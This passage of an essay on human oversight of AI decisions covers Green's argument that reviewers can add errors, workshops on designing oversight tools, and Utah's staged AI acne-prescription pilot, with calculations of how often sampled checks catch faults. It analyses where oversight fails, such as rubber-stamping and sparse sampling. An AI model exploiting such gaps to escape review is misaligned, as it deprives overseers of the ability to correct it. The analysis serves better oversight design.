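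Even a reasonably good reviewer can fail to reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That fixes 20 mistakes and adds 19, leaving 49. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 4 and adds about 20, leaving 26. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, review helps only when:

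*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

As an AI becomes safer, it gets harder for a human reviewer to improve on its decisions, so people who want review only to prevent harm should eventually stop wanting it. Anyone who accepts figures showing that review adds harm, and still wants a reviewer, is willing to bear that harm to keep a human in charge.

The second flaw Green identifies, a false sense of security, is the opposite of exaggerated dread. If a weak reviewer reassures people, they may fear an AI system less than they should. In an opinion piece quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he extends the warning to human involvement that policymakers call "meaningful". But his evidence that reviewers miss errors is stronger than his evidence that having a reviewer makes claimants feel safer, and the first doesn't establish the second.

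A routine check also gives the claimant no personal control. The official may never speak to them, and they may not know that a check took place. In an appeal, the claimant decides whether to start the process and can add information the software did not have. For example, they can tell the reviewer that the software confused two people with the same name, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the error unaided. This may help explain why appeals mattered more than human involvement to people in the British permit study.

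### Better reviewers or better institutions

One reply to Green is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, start from four conditions that other researchers have proposed for an effective overseer:

- the power to intervene
- enough knowledge to recognise a problem
- control over their own conduct, which someone exhausted may lack
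- the motivation to do the job properly

California's definition of human involvement covers the first two conditions fairly well, because it requires reviewers to have authority and to understand the output. It has no rule about how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour or whether they stay engaged through the day.

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops with people trained in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a poor way to find serious errors.

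The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues used these preferences and existing research on job design to draw up twelve considerations for people who build oversight software. The argument that bored reviewers stop paying attention is persuasive. But the participants sketched their ideas on paper, which can't show whether a better screen would help anyone catch more mistakes.

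Green is sceptical of relying on design because, for example, explaining an algorithm's answer can make people more inclined to accept it even when it is wrong. Agencies could instead ask reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the AI's, at least in a sample of cases. That should make it harder for reviewers to simply agree with the AI, but it would use up much of the time the AI saves.

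He proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This resembles the data centre votes more than an opt-out, because people would decide together whether to accept the system. A claimant who opposed the system could not opt out if the public approved it.

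The two replies can work together. An agency that had to prove its reviewers were effective would have good reason to give them more time and better software. LOTI's requirement that review be timely, meaningful and competent would also be easier to enforce if agencies had to measure how many errors their reviewers caught.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how control changes as an organisation gradually withdraws the human reviewer. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

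| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription | A wrong prescription reaching the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Continued use of a wrong treatment |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Repeated errors, if they appear in the sample |

The physician's control shifts from each case to the system as a whole. At the last stage, the physician is more likely to catch a recurring fault than an isolated error. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 10 at random. If only one of the 200 is wrong, the chance of finding it is 5%. If a fault affects 20 of them, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%, and the physician would probably discover a persistent fault within two or three weeks.

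The earlier stages provide evidence for loosening the review, but they only test for fairly common mistakes. If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 patients, there is a 90% chance that it will make none in the first 100 and a 61% chance that it will make none in the first 500. This may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, because the worst outcome is limited. The same thresholds would be much less reassuring for a drug that occasionally kills. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where a rare mistake could matter more.

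A clean record might also reflect the physician's habits more than the AI's accuracy. A doctor who approves 100 plausible prescriptions in a row may have checked each one carefully or got used to agreeing. The people running the pilot could test this by slipping in a few fictional patients for whom the AI's choice is known to be wrong. If the doctor approved those prescriptions, the absence of corrections would be poor evidence that the AI was ready for less supervision.

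The stages also offer an unusual chance to study dread. The 95th patient and the 105th use the same service for the same complaint, and both presumably chose it over a visit to a doctor. They differ mainly in whether a physician approves the prescription before they receive it. Researchers could tell patients on either side of each threshold which kind of review they will get, then ask how worried they are and how likely they think a mistake is.

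Because so few patients fall near each threshold, one pilot could detect only a large difference. A dozen similar pilots could together show whether patients worry more when the doctor is less involved, even if they don't expect a worse prescription.
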